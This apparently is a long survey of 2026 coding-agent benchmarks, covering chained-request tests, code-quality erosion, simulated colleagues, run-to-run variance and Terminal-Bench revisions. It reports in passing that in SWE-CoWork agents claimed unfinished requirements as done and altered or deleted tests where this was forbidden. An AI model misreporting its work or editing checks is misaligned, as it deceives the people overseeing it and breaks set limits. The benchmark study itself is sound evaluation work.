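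Language models do part of the grading, and they make mistakes. In ProjDevBench's code review, the model answered about 15% of yes-or-no questions differently from human experts. If three of a task's blockers depended on a grader with that error rate, a flawless patch would pass all three only about 62% of the time. Cognition limits this risk by using ordinary tests wherever a computer can check the result. Each task author also tries to get a bad solution past the rubric, writes a valid alternative solution to check that the rubric accepts it, and supplies four solutions of varying quality to check that better ones score higher.

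These are sensible precautions, but the launch post doesn't report how often the graders agree with the maintainers. Its main accuracy claim, an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, is also ambiguous because it refers in one place to wrong solutions that pass and in another to errors of both kinds. As with Real-SWE, the tasks are private, so outsiders can't check the grading.

Cognition also competes with some of the companies it ranks. It sells Devin, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes its own model by citing a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. Cognition is also a customer of Anthropic, whose models lead the benchmark. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and a creator of FrontierCode, praises Fable 5 as a model he would leave running in Devin overnight.

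There is little sign that Cognition has tilted the results towards its own product. SWE-2 was seventh on LLM Reference's list for version 1.1, and the score Cognition published for it on version 2.0 is barely half of Opus 5.5's. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and the improvement doesn't seem specific to FrontierCode. SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 6.2 on 2.0 and 4.5 on DeepSWE, which another company runs. On version 1.1, however, SWE-2 ran in Devin and Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent, so the harness may account for some of the 5.8 points that Cognition credits to its training.

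## Long series of changes and work with other people

FrontierCode and the other benchmarks of changes to existing code give the agent one task, grade the result and discard it. In ordinary use, each change stays in the project, and later changes build on it and any unnoticed mistakes it contains. The person requesting a change may also know only some of its requirements, while colleagues know the rest. Several benchmarks from 2026 add one of these two conditions, and agents that do well on single tasks often fail to finish the tasks in these benchmarks.

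### Twenty requests on one repository

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. They looked for consecutive commits (saved changes) in which the developers had changed code and tests together, and kept them only if the new tests failed before the change and passed after it. Language models wrote each request, mainly from the new tests. Models from three families then checked the request against those tests until all three accepted the same wording. The researchers included a chain in the benchmark only if the developers' own patches passed every hidden test at every step.

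The agent gets the requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation. It starts from the code it left after the previous request, with no memory of the earlier work. After each submission, the grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent isn't shown the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. Cuadron and Gupta call a submission a silent miss if the request's own tests fail. If a test that passed before the submission fails after it, that counts as a regression.

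A chain is complete if every hidden test passes after request 20. A stricter measure also requires that every request passed at its own step and that no test that had passed later failed. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Chains complete | Complete with no mistake on the way | Chains with a regression | Complete in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
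| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.2% |
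| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 60.0% |

On average, the models completed 51% of chains, and 39% without a mistake on the way. Cuadron and Gupta contrast this with the 95% of requests that the same models complete one at a time. Much of that drop comes from small failure rates compounding over a chain. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each request would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Cuadron and Gupta put the failure rate at 3% to 6% per request, which would give between 29% and 54%, almost exactly the range in the strict column. So a small, constant failure rate is enough to explain the strict scores, even if agents don't get worse as a chain goes on.

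The failures aren't really independent, though. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten models and another 16% by none, while independent failures would have produced fewer than one such chain. Some chains contain a request that nearly every model fails, and rerunning the agent on those chains helps little.

### How a missed request affects the next one

In a chain, the agent works on code that it wrote itself and that nobody has checked. Cuadron and Gupta ran separate experiments to find out which of these matters. First they gave agents the next request on top of code that had passed all the tests for earlier requests, written by either the agent or the original developers. The agents succeeded about as often in both cases, with an average difference of 1 point and a maximum of 3.6.

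When agents received the next request straight after an undetected mistake, their failure rate rose by 18 percentage points on average, nearly tripling. Part of the rise occurred because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. But when agents attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 points less often. Because this comparison holds the request constant, it gives the best estimate of how much one undetected mistake raises the failure rate.

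In the main runs, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell as more earlier requests were still failing, from 93.9% with none to 89.4% with one, 78.3% with two and 69.1% with three or more. The drop from none to one is smaller than in the controlled experiment, probably because the failing request could be anywhere earlier in the chain and unrelated to the current one.

Agents seldom find these mistakes on their own. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of newly failing tests passed again after the next request. When the evaluators told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one round of repair, the range rose to between 28% and 60%. Sending that message after every failed request raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also increased the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points. For the two models on which Cuadron and Gupta tested this, naming the failing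 tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. A developer can give this kind of feedback without writing tests by trying out each feature before asking for the next.

A second agent can't yet replace that developer. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and the verdicts were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models approved 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

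Changing the harness didn't measurably improve the results either. Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models on 58 chains in Codex CLI, OpenHands and pi, a minimal terminal agent, and compared each result with the same model's result in mini-SWE-agent. In five of the twelve comparisons, the model completed fewer chains in the other harness, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. No comparison showed a gain whose interval excluded zero. The models also failed at largely the same requests in every harness. One chain out of 58 equals 1.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points, and it didn't include Claude Code. Still, the results make it unlikely that mini-SWE-agent's simplicity explains the low scores.

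Many of the repositories are small, and a request doesn't always depend on the one before it, so a chain of 20 in BOBA may be easier than 20 successive changes to one feature. No human has reviewed the text of the requests. If some requests omit details that their tests require, as happened in SWE-Bench Pro, agents can fail through no fault of their own, and even a few such requests in a chain of 20 would noticeably lower completion. Two models that couldn't see the tests solved 78% of the requests between them. The evaluators checked the other 22% for missing information and either rewrote them or kept them as hard but fair.

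Three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, could also reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word. They didn't complete more of the chains from projects they had memorised, but the margin of error on that comparison is 12 to 18 points, large enough to hide a real advantage.

### Code that becomes harder to extend

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with an empty folder and has to build on its own design, whereas BOBA's chains start from a project that people designed. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, again without the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what a user or another program can observe, so the agent decides how to organize the code.

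In one of the problems, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to search Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches for patterns in the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the program at the first checkpoint has to rewrite much of it at the second and again at the fifth.

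Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, mostly from the first half of 2026, in their makers' own harnesses. None solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing the core tests, which check what the specification explicitly mentions or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and all the tests, new and old, at 14.8%. The last figure is partly a result of the scoring, because an agent that makes a mistake at the second checkpoint and never fixes it fails every later checkpoint too.

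The more unusual part of *SlopCodeBench* is its two measures of code quality. One is verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The other, structural erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function f gets a mass

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and so grows with every branch. Erosion is then

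erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and each small one has a mass of 16, so erosion is 160/320, or 50%. The agent then has to add a feature, and it can do so in two ways that may both pass the same tests. If it adds branches to the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 25 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 300/460, or 65%. If it writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 160/352, or 45%.

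Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. By the end, erosion averaged 49% for GPT-5.5 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.7. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Its verbosity also grew 6.6 times as fast per step as in the human projects' histories, though that ratio depends on how much human history one treats as equivalent to a checkpoint.

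Prompts that asked for clean code produced a better first version, cutting its verbosity by up to about a third. The code then got worse at the same pace as code written without these prompts, by about 1.3 points per checkpoint. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

It is less clear whether the untidy code makes agents fail. The share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled, but later checkpoints may simply be harder. Orlanski and colleagues can't separate the two causes, because they never replace the agent's code with a clean version. They chose this so that the agent would have to build on its own earlier decisions. Cuadron and Gupta did make such a replacement, and found that agents' code was nearly as good a base as the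 developers' once it had passed its tests. That result might not hold for programs that the agent designed entirely by itself. Running the later checkpoints of *SlopCodeBench* from a well-designed reference solution would settle the question, and would also be worth repeating with the models of late 2026.

### Requirements that colleagues hold

In a company, the agent may not even have a full specification to extend. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a software company in which an agent has to find out what to build. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories, covering 11 programming languages. For each assignment, the agent joins 26 simulated colleagues who have different responsibilities and know different things.

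*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a typical assignment. The agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words. It can search a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code reviews. It can also write to its colleagues, about six of whom hold requirements it needs. Some of the information conflicts. The agent has eight hours to work out what is required, write and test the code, and leave a note about what it has finished. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines across 60 files on average.

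Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the target tests (those that fail before the change and should pass after it), and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9%. But Opus 5.5 completed only 7 of the 101 assignments, and GPT-6 Astra completed 8. The best of the other nine models, Seed Evolving, passed 39.1% of the tests and completed one assignment.

All-or-nothing grading can produce a gap like this, as it does on Real-SWE. If each assignment has six parts, one for what each colleague knows, and the agent has an independent 63% chance of getting each part right, it completes about 6% of assignments (0.63⁶), close to what the two leaders achieved. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same pattern in a Stripe benchmark of payment integrations. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every check, which is about what five independent checks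 would produce if each had a 78.1% chance of passing.

The same calculation fails, however, for an experiment in which *SWE-CoWork* gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, so that they didn't have to ask anybody. Both models' test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra. If each assignment had six independent parts, GPT-6 Astra should then have completed about 24% of the assignments (0.79⁶), or 24, but it still completed 8.

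If every assignment counts equally in the average, GPT-6 Astra had 8 perfect assignments before the change and averaged about 60% on the other 93. With the full requirements, its average on those 93 rose to about 77%, but none of them became perfect. One explanation is that most assignments contain at least one requirement that the agent can't implement, however clear the wording. Another is that some tests check things that even the full requirements leave out, as many did in SWE-Bench Pro before its repair. The code and data for *SWE-CoWork* are public, so outsiders could audit its tests too. Until they do, the 8% is weaker evidence about agents than the 63%, because one faulty test is enough to make an assignment impossible.

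The records of Opus 5.5's runs show failures at several stages, so faulty tests can't explain everything that went wrong. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about items on the project board to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never came back to the question.

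Among the failed tests that the analysis could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though Opus 5.5 knew the requirement. In its closing notes, it reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of those failed their tests. This is the same problem as Cuadron and Gupta's silent misses, except that here a colleague would also have been told in writing that the work was finished. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests.

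GPT-6 Astra classified the behaviour in these records, and Xuan and colleagues describe the links they draw between behaviour and results as exploratory. The reasons given for failed tests depend on that classification, but the counts of failed tests don't.

Agents can score higher than this even with simulated colleagues and all-or-nothing grading. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on 56 simulated days of general office work, each with 15 colleagues. An agent completes a day only if it meets every obligation and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, though 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The work involves company procedures rather than thousands of lines of new code, which suggests that much of the difficulty in *SWE-CoWork* comes from the size of the programming job.

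### Asking for the missing part of a specification

*ICAE-Bench* better isolates how well an agent asks questions. The agent builds 480 projects from scratch, across 12 languages. For each project, the evaluators write a complete specification, averaging about 6,800 tokens, then shorten it to a vague product request of about 280 tokens. The agent can ask a simulated stakeholder up to 16 questions. The stakeholder is a language model that can only pass on answers the evaluators prepared, covering at most three points per reply. If a question matches none of these answers, the agent gets a standard fallback reply. The stakeholder can't leak the solution because it has no access to the original code or the hidden tests.

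All six models ran in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of the test cases and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. Here too, few projects passed every test, between 1 and 13 of the 480 depending on the model. Opus 4.8 uncovered 69.6% of the hidden requirements, close to the 64% that Opus 5.5 obtained in *SWE-CoWork*. GPT-5.5 uncovered slightly more, 73.7%, but its score on the test cases was a point lower, so uncovering more requirements didn't by itself lead to better programs.

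On a subset of 50 small projects, the evaluators varied how much the agent knew from the start. In one version, they attached every prepared question and answer to the vague request, so the agent didn't need to ask but still got the information in fragments. In another version, they supplied the original, complete specification. Four of the six models, including the three Claude and GPT models, did better with the complete specification. This suggests that part of the difficulty is fitting many separate answers together, which would also help explain why Opus 5.5 failed so many requirements that it had learned about in *SWE-CoWork*.

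Examples that the agent could run helped more. When the evaluators put files with the public test cases into the project folder, GLM-5.1's pass rate on the small projects rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could have obtained the same cases by asking, so most of the gain probably came from having them as files it could run to check its work. MirrorCode's visible tests gave agents the same advantage.

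### Finding facts in a team's messages

Some of the information an agent needs is scattered through old conversations. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find it. The benchmark has 140 questions about a workspace in Slack, the messaging service, with 15 channels, about 3,000 messages, 14 code repositories and 9 shared documents. The agent doesn't change any code.

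To avoid publishing anybody's private messages, Li and colleagues created the workspace by doing research projects in it. People acted as project leads, and agents such as Cursor and Claude Code acted as research assistants, reporting on Slack as they worked. People wrote about 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%.

The largest group of questions is about specific facts. The next largest group can't be answered properly, for instance because the questions are about a result that nobody produced, and the agent has to recognise this and explain why. The rest require a summary or an observation that can only be made from many messages, such as which team member does none of the work. Each result is an average over three runs.

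| Harness | Model | Finding facts | Unanswerable questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Gemini 4 Argon | 70.7% | 90.3% | 80.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.8% | 71.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Grok Build | Grok 4.7 | 64.9% | 56.9% | 65.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-6 Astra | 62.1% | 54.2% | 60.5% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 42.4% | 46.3% |

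The Gemini CLI result is weak evidence about the harness, since Li and colleagues ran it only with older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in Gemini CLI than in OpenHands, where it scored 38.8%. But OpenHands beat Claude Code by about 4 points with Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex CLI by about 6 points with GPT-5.5. The overall score gives the four kinds of question equal weight, although one kind has 58 questions and another only 14, so differences of a few points can come from a handful of answers.

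The leading systems differ more on unanswerable questions than on fact-finding. On 25% of the unanswerable questions, GPT-6 Astra gave a specific answer first and mentioned only at the end that the answer rested on a different premise. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code did this on 8%. A developer who reads only the first line of such a response would believe something false about the project.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of giving agents the same messages. In the main test, agents searched Slack and listed a channel's history with tools connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to other services. In the comparison, they got the whole workspace as exported files, which they could search with ordinary terminal commands. Every agent did better with the files, by an average of 7.85%. For Claude Code with Opus 5.5, costs fell by 54%.

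In the records, the search tool wrapped every message in extra data that filled up the context, while agents with files tended to read whole conversations. This may explain the difference. Li and colleagues wrote the Slack tools themselves, so a leaner tool might remove part of the difference. A company with millions of messages and rules about who may read them couldn't simply export everything to a folder. But for a small team, giving the agent files looks like an easy improvement that doesn't require changing the model.

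### How closely simulated colleagues resemble real ones

SlackBench uses a fixed record, so nobody in it can answer questions. The colleagues in *SWE-CoWork* can answer questions, but one language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all of them. Cornelißen points out that the paper doesn't examine whether real colleagues would answer differently.

Real colleagues would probably behave differently from *ICAE-Bench*'s simulated stakeholder, and this could raise or lower scores. Scores could rise because a product manager might mention a requirement the agent hadn't asked about, or notice something missing from a half-finished feature. The simulated stakeholder can't do either. About a fifth of Opus 4.8's questions got only its fallback reply, and some of these may have been reasonable questions that a real person would have answered or settled on the spot. Scores could fall because real colleagues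 forget things, contradict themselves and lose patience with an agent that asks many questions.

Simulated people are limited in what they can say because the model playing the stakeholder might otherwise invent a requirement that the tests don't check, or give away the solution. A script makes the test fair and repeatable, but it leaves out much of what makes colleagues useful.

*SWE-Together* (2026) and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) base their simulated users on recorded sessions to make them more realistic. In *SWE-Together*, which uses sessions between developers and coding agents, the simulated user pursues the original developer's goals and steps in only under conditions taken from the recording. The evaluators also measure how much of the developer's intent the simulated user conveys and how often it has to correct the agent. Using recorded sessions ties the requests to what a real person wanted,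 but the recordings can't show how that person would have reacted to a different agent's mistakes.

*SWE-DIVE* (2026) gives its simulated users different personalities. In a preliminary test with only 11 tasks, agents broke more existing code when users changed their requirements or left them open. This tentative result fits with *SWE-CoWork*, where agents had trouble keeping track of what people had told them.

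There is little direct evidence on how realistic simulated users are. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) lists human review of its simulated users as a next step. *UserSWE* (2026) cites *Lost in Simulation*, a study whose title describes users simulated by language models as unreliable proxies for human users in tests of agents. If engineers played the colleagues in even ten or twenty *SWE-CoWork* assignments, with the same facts and the same freedom to answer as they liked, the comparison would show whether Opus 5.5 still obtained only 64% of the information it needed.

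## Random variation and machine limits in benchmark scores

Many published comparisons between coding agents show differences of only a few points, and several use a single run of each configuration. Repeating a run with nothing changed will almost always produce a different score. Part of the variation comes from the model and part from the machines and services around it, and either part can be large enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard.

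### Why a rerun gives a different score

A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each one at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, because the servers handle requests in batches and split the arithmetic across processors, which changes how the numbers round. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

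Everything an agent writes becomes input for what it writes next, so one different token can change the rest of a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. In two runs at temperature 0, the agent had to make the `Paginator` class work with ordinary Python loops. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

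To measure how much scores vary between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two simple harnesses at two temperatures, running each of the twelve setups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Evaluators may choose temperature 0 to get repeatable results, but it didn't reduce the variation. It also lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark), from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

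The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is larger than the gap between two typical runs. The standard deviation across runs of the same setup ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a 2-point lead based on one run of each agent is weak evidence that the leading agent is better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

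An agent's average score can stay steady across runs even when many tasks pass in one run and fail in another. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early harness with GPT-4 on a subset of SWE-bench. Every run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Each run therefore missed nearly half of the tasks that the agent solved across all six.

The models in both studies are far weaker than those of late 2026, and neither of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses used compaction. A strong agent passes many tasks every time, which reduces the variation between runs, but long sessions give two runs more chances to diverge. It isn't obvious which effect is larger in cases such as Claude Code working on a task that takes all day.

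### How far off a pass rate can be

Reruns measure how much a score varies on the same tasks. For an agent's pass rate on other work of the same kind, both formulas given for Real-SWE reduce, with one attempt at each task, to a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors in either direction. An agent that passes 48% of 50 tasks has a standard error of 7.1 points and a margin of ±14, so its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 62%. An agent that passes 80% of 445 tasks has a standard error of 1.9 points and a margin of ±4. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of the work in question, which a benchmark's tasks never quite are, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

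As with Real-SWE, repeated attempts at the same tasks can't replace additional tasks. Five attempts at each of 89 tasks also produce 445 results, but the margin can then be as wide as ±8.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents' scores can differ by more than chance would explain even when their margins of error overlap widely. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks (60%) and agent B solves 24 (48%), each with a margin of about ±14 percentage points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so only tasks that one solved and the other failed can favour either agent. If B solved no task that A failed, their results differ on exactly six tasks, and A solved all six.

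If neither agent were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The probability that all six land on the same side, whichever side that is, is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With so few disagreements, the result is fragile. If one of the six had favoured B instead, the p-value would be 0.22.

Random flips make this harder because they add disagreements unrelated to which agent is better. If the tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that two runs of the same setup disagree on about 110 tasks. With that many random disagreements, one agent needs to win about 21 more of the disputed tasks than the other, a lead of just over 4 points, before a single pair of runs reaches the threshold.

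The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the disagreements are independent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating these systems, warns that a small p-value doesn't make a comparison of single scores reliable. If the model's servers were slow while agent B was running, several of its tasks might have timed out together, and the test would count each timeout as separate evidence against B. Running both agents several times, on different days, is the best protection. In a comparison of harnesses, rerunning one unchanged configuration shows how many task results change even when the harness doesn't.

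### Memory and processor limits

The way a system enforces memory and processor limits can also change benchmark scores. Anthropic found this when its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because containers crashed. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and killed it as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's service tolerated brief overruns.

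Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes the experiment that followed. The same Claude model attempted the same tasks in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. Anthropic gives the most detail on three of them:

| Limit on memory and processor | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
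|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the agent must have been solving tasks with approaches that had exceeded the earlier limits. On a task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and under a strict limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A strict limit therefore favors the second approach, though the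 first would work just as well on a normal laptop.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly at busy hours, but it hasn't measured this.

Few evaluators would use either extreme, and Terminal-Bench scores varied by just under 2 points across the moderate settings. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of any lead below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. This rule is, if anything, lenient for a benchmark of 89 tasks, because variation from hardware adds to variation from chance.

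Infrastructure problems sometimes keep tasks out of the score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for this reason when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. The 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the benchmark, and many of the leads reported on it are smaller than 4.6 percentage points.

### Terminal-Bench and its repairs

A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container, a reference solution, tests, and limits on time, memory and processors. The tasks include compiling old software, repairing a Git repository and training small models, and later versions add accounting and music, so only part of the benchmark is software development. Terminal-Bench (2025) launched that May with 80 tasks. Six months later, Merrill and Shaw (2025) replaced them with a harder and more carefully checked set, described in *Introducing Terminal-Bench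 2.0 and Harbor*. One of the old tasks was to download a YouTube video, and a solution that worked one day might fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in the new set, version 2.0, even though people and language models had reviewed them all before release. In 16 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a package or a web page, and in 8, the container or its limits caused failures. Some tasks had more than one fault. The repaired set came out in May 2026 as version 2.1.

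Buchanan and colleagues argue that a benchmark should be maintained like any other program that depends on outside packages and services, with bug reports, automatic checks and numbered releases. In their workflow, one agent gathers the evidence on a task, a second proposes a diagnosis and a repair, and a third reruns the reference solution and challenges the diagnosis. A human maintainer then decides. The paper's precision and recall imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 eventually repaired, so the maintainers still had considerable work to do.

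The repairs changed absolute scores much more than rankings. Among 19 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points according to Terminal-Bench (2026), and climbed three places. No combination moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958. Pass rates on individual tasks changed a great deal. The average for `polyglot-c-py` rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. The average for another task fell from 53% to 37% because a broken container had allowed wrong answers to pass.

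Buchanan and colleagues also examined the time limits and found that more than half of all failed attempts on version 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, though the harnesses ran different models. These figures exclude roughly 27% of the original attempts, which the researchers had to discard because of infrastructure failures. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness. Most of that gap disappeared when the agents could take up to 32 times as long. Codex CLI's advantage was mainly speed, which is useful, but a reader who saw only the standard scores would probably have concluded that it could solve harder problems.

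### Why scores from different versions can't be compared

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main changes | Claude Code with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release | – |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, better-checked tasks | – |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | 83.8% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New and harder tasks | 33.8% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 repaired, eight hours for every task | 44.5% |
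| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | Tests corrected and made harder to cheat | – |

Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on version 2.1 because the tasks changed. The benchmark's maintainers more or less intended the drop, since they had asked contributors for tasks that the best models would solve at most 30% of the time.

No conversion factor can correct for such changes, because they affect each agent differently. Between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, Fable 5 gained almost 11 points, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI gained 3, and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code lost 2. GPT-5.6 Sol was narrowly ahead of Fable 5 on version 3.0 and is 7 points behind on 4.0. The maintainers removed two tasks that every current model solved, which lowers scores, and two that models refused to attempt, which tends to raise them. They also gave agents more time, which helps only those that were running out of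 it. Different effort settings may also explain some of the score changes.

Since version 4.0, the version number has shown whether old results can be reused. A new first digit means that the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed, so evaluators must rerun every agent. If only the second digit is new, the tests have changed, and evaluators can apply them to saved work. If only the third digit is new, old results remain valid. The update to 4.1 changed the tests, so Artificial Analysis regraded the agents' saved outputs. Regrading also involved chance, because some tests gave different verdicts on the same output from one grading to the next. In those cases Artificial Analysis kept the old score.

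Within a single version, the leading agents may still be too close to rank. On Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, the top five entries score between 85.8% and 87.4%, each with a margin of 1.4 to 1.9 points. Scores are further apart on version 4.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at 64.8%, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code at 61.8% and GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI at 58.2%, with margins of about 3 points. For version 4.1, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page lists GitHub's Copilot Fusion first at 71.2%, with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tied for second at 65.8%.

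The 3-point margins cover only the variation between runs on the same 66 tasks. Opus 5.5's score of 64.8% could be almost 12 points too high or too low as an estimate of how it would do on other terminal work of this kind.

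## One model in three harnesses, with repeat runs as a control

Most comparisons of harnesses run each configuration only once, so a difference of a few points between two harnesses could be due to chance. Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, for example, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. The same model's pass rates in any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points.

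Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and added the missing control by repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. No harness led across the models, and switching harnesses changed about as many task results as rerunning the same one. However, one model cost up to four times as much in one harness as in another.

### Models, tasks and conditions

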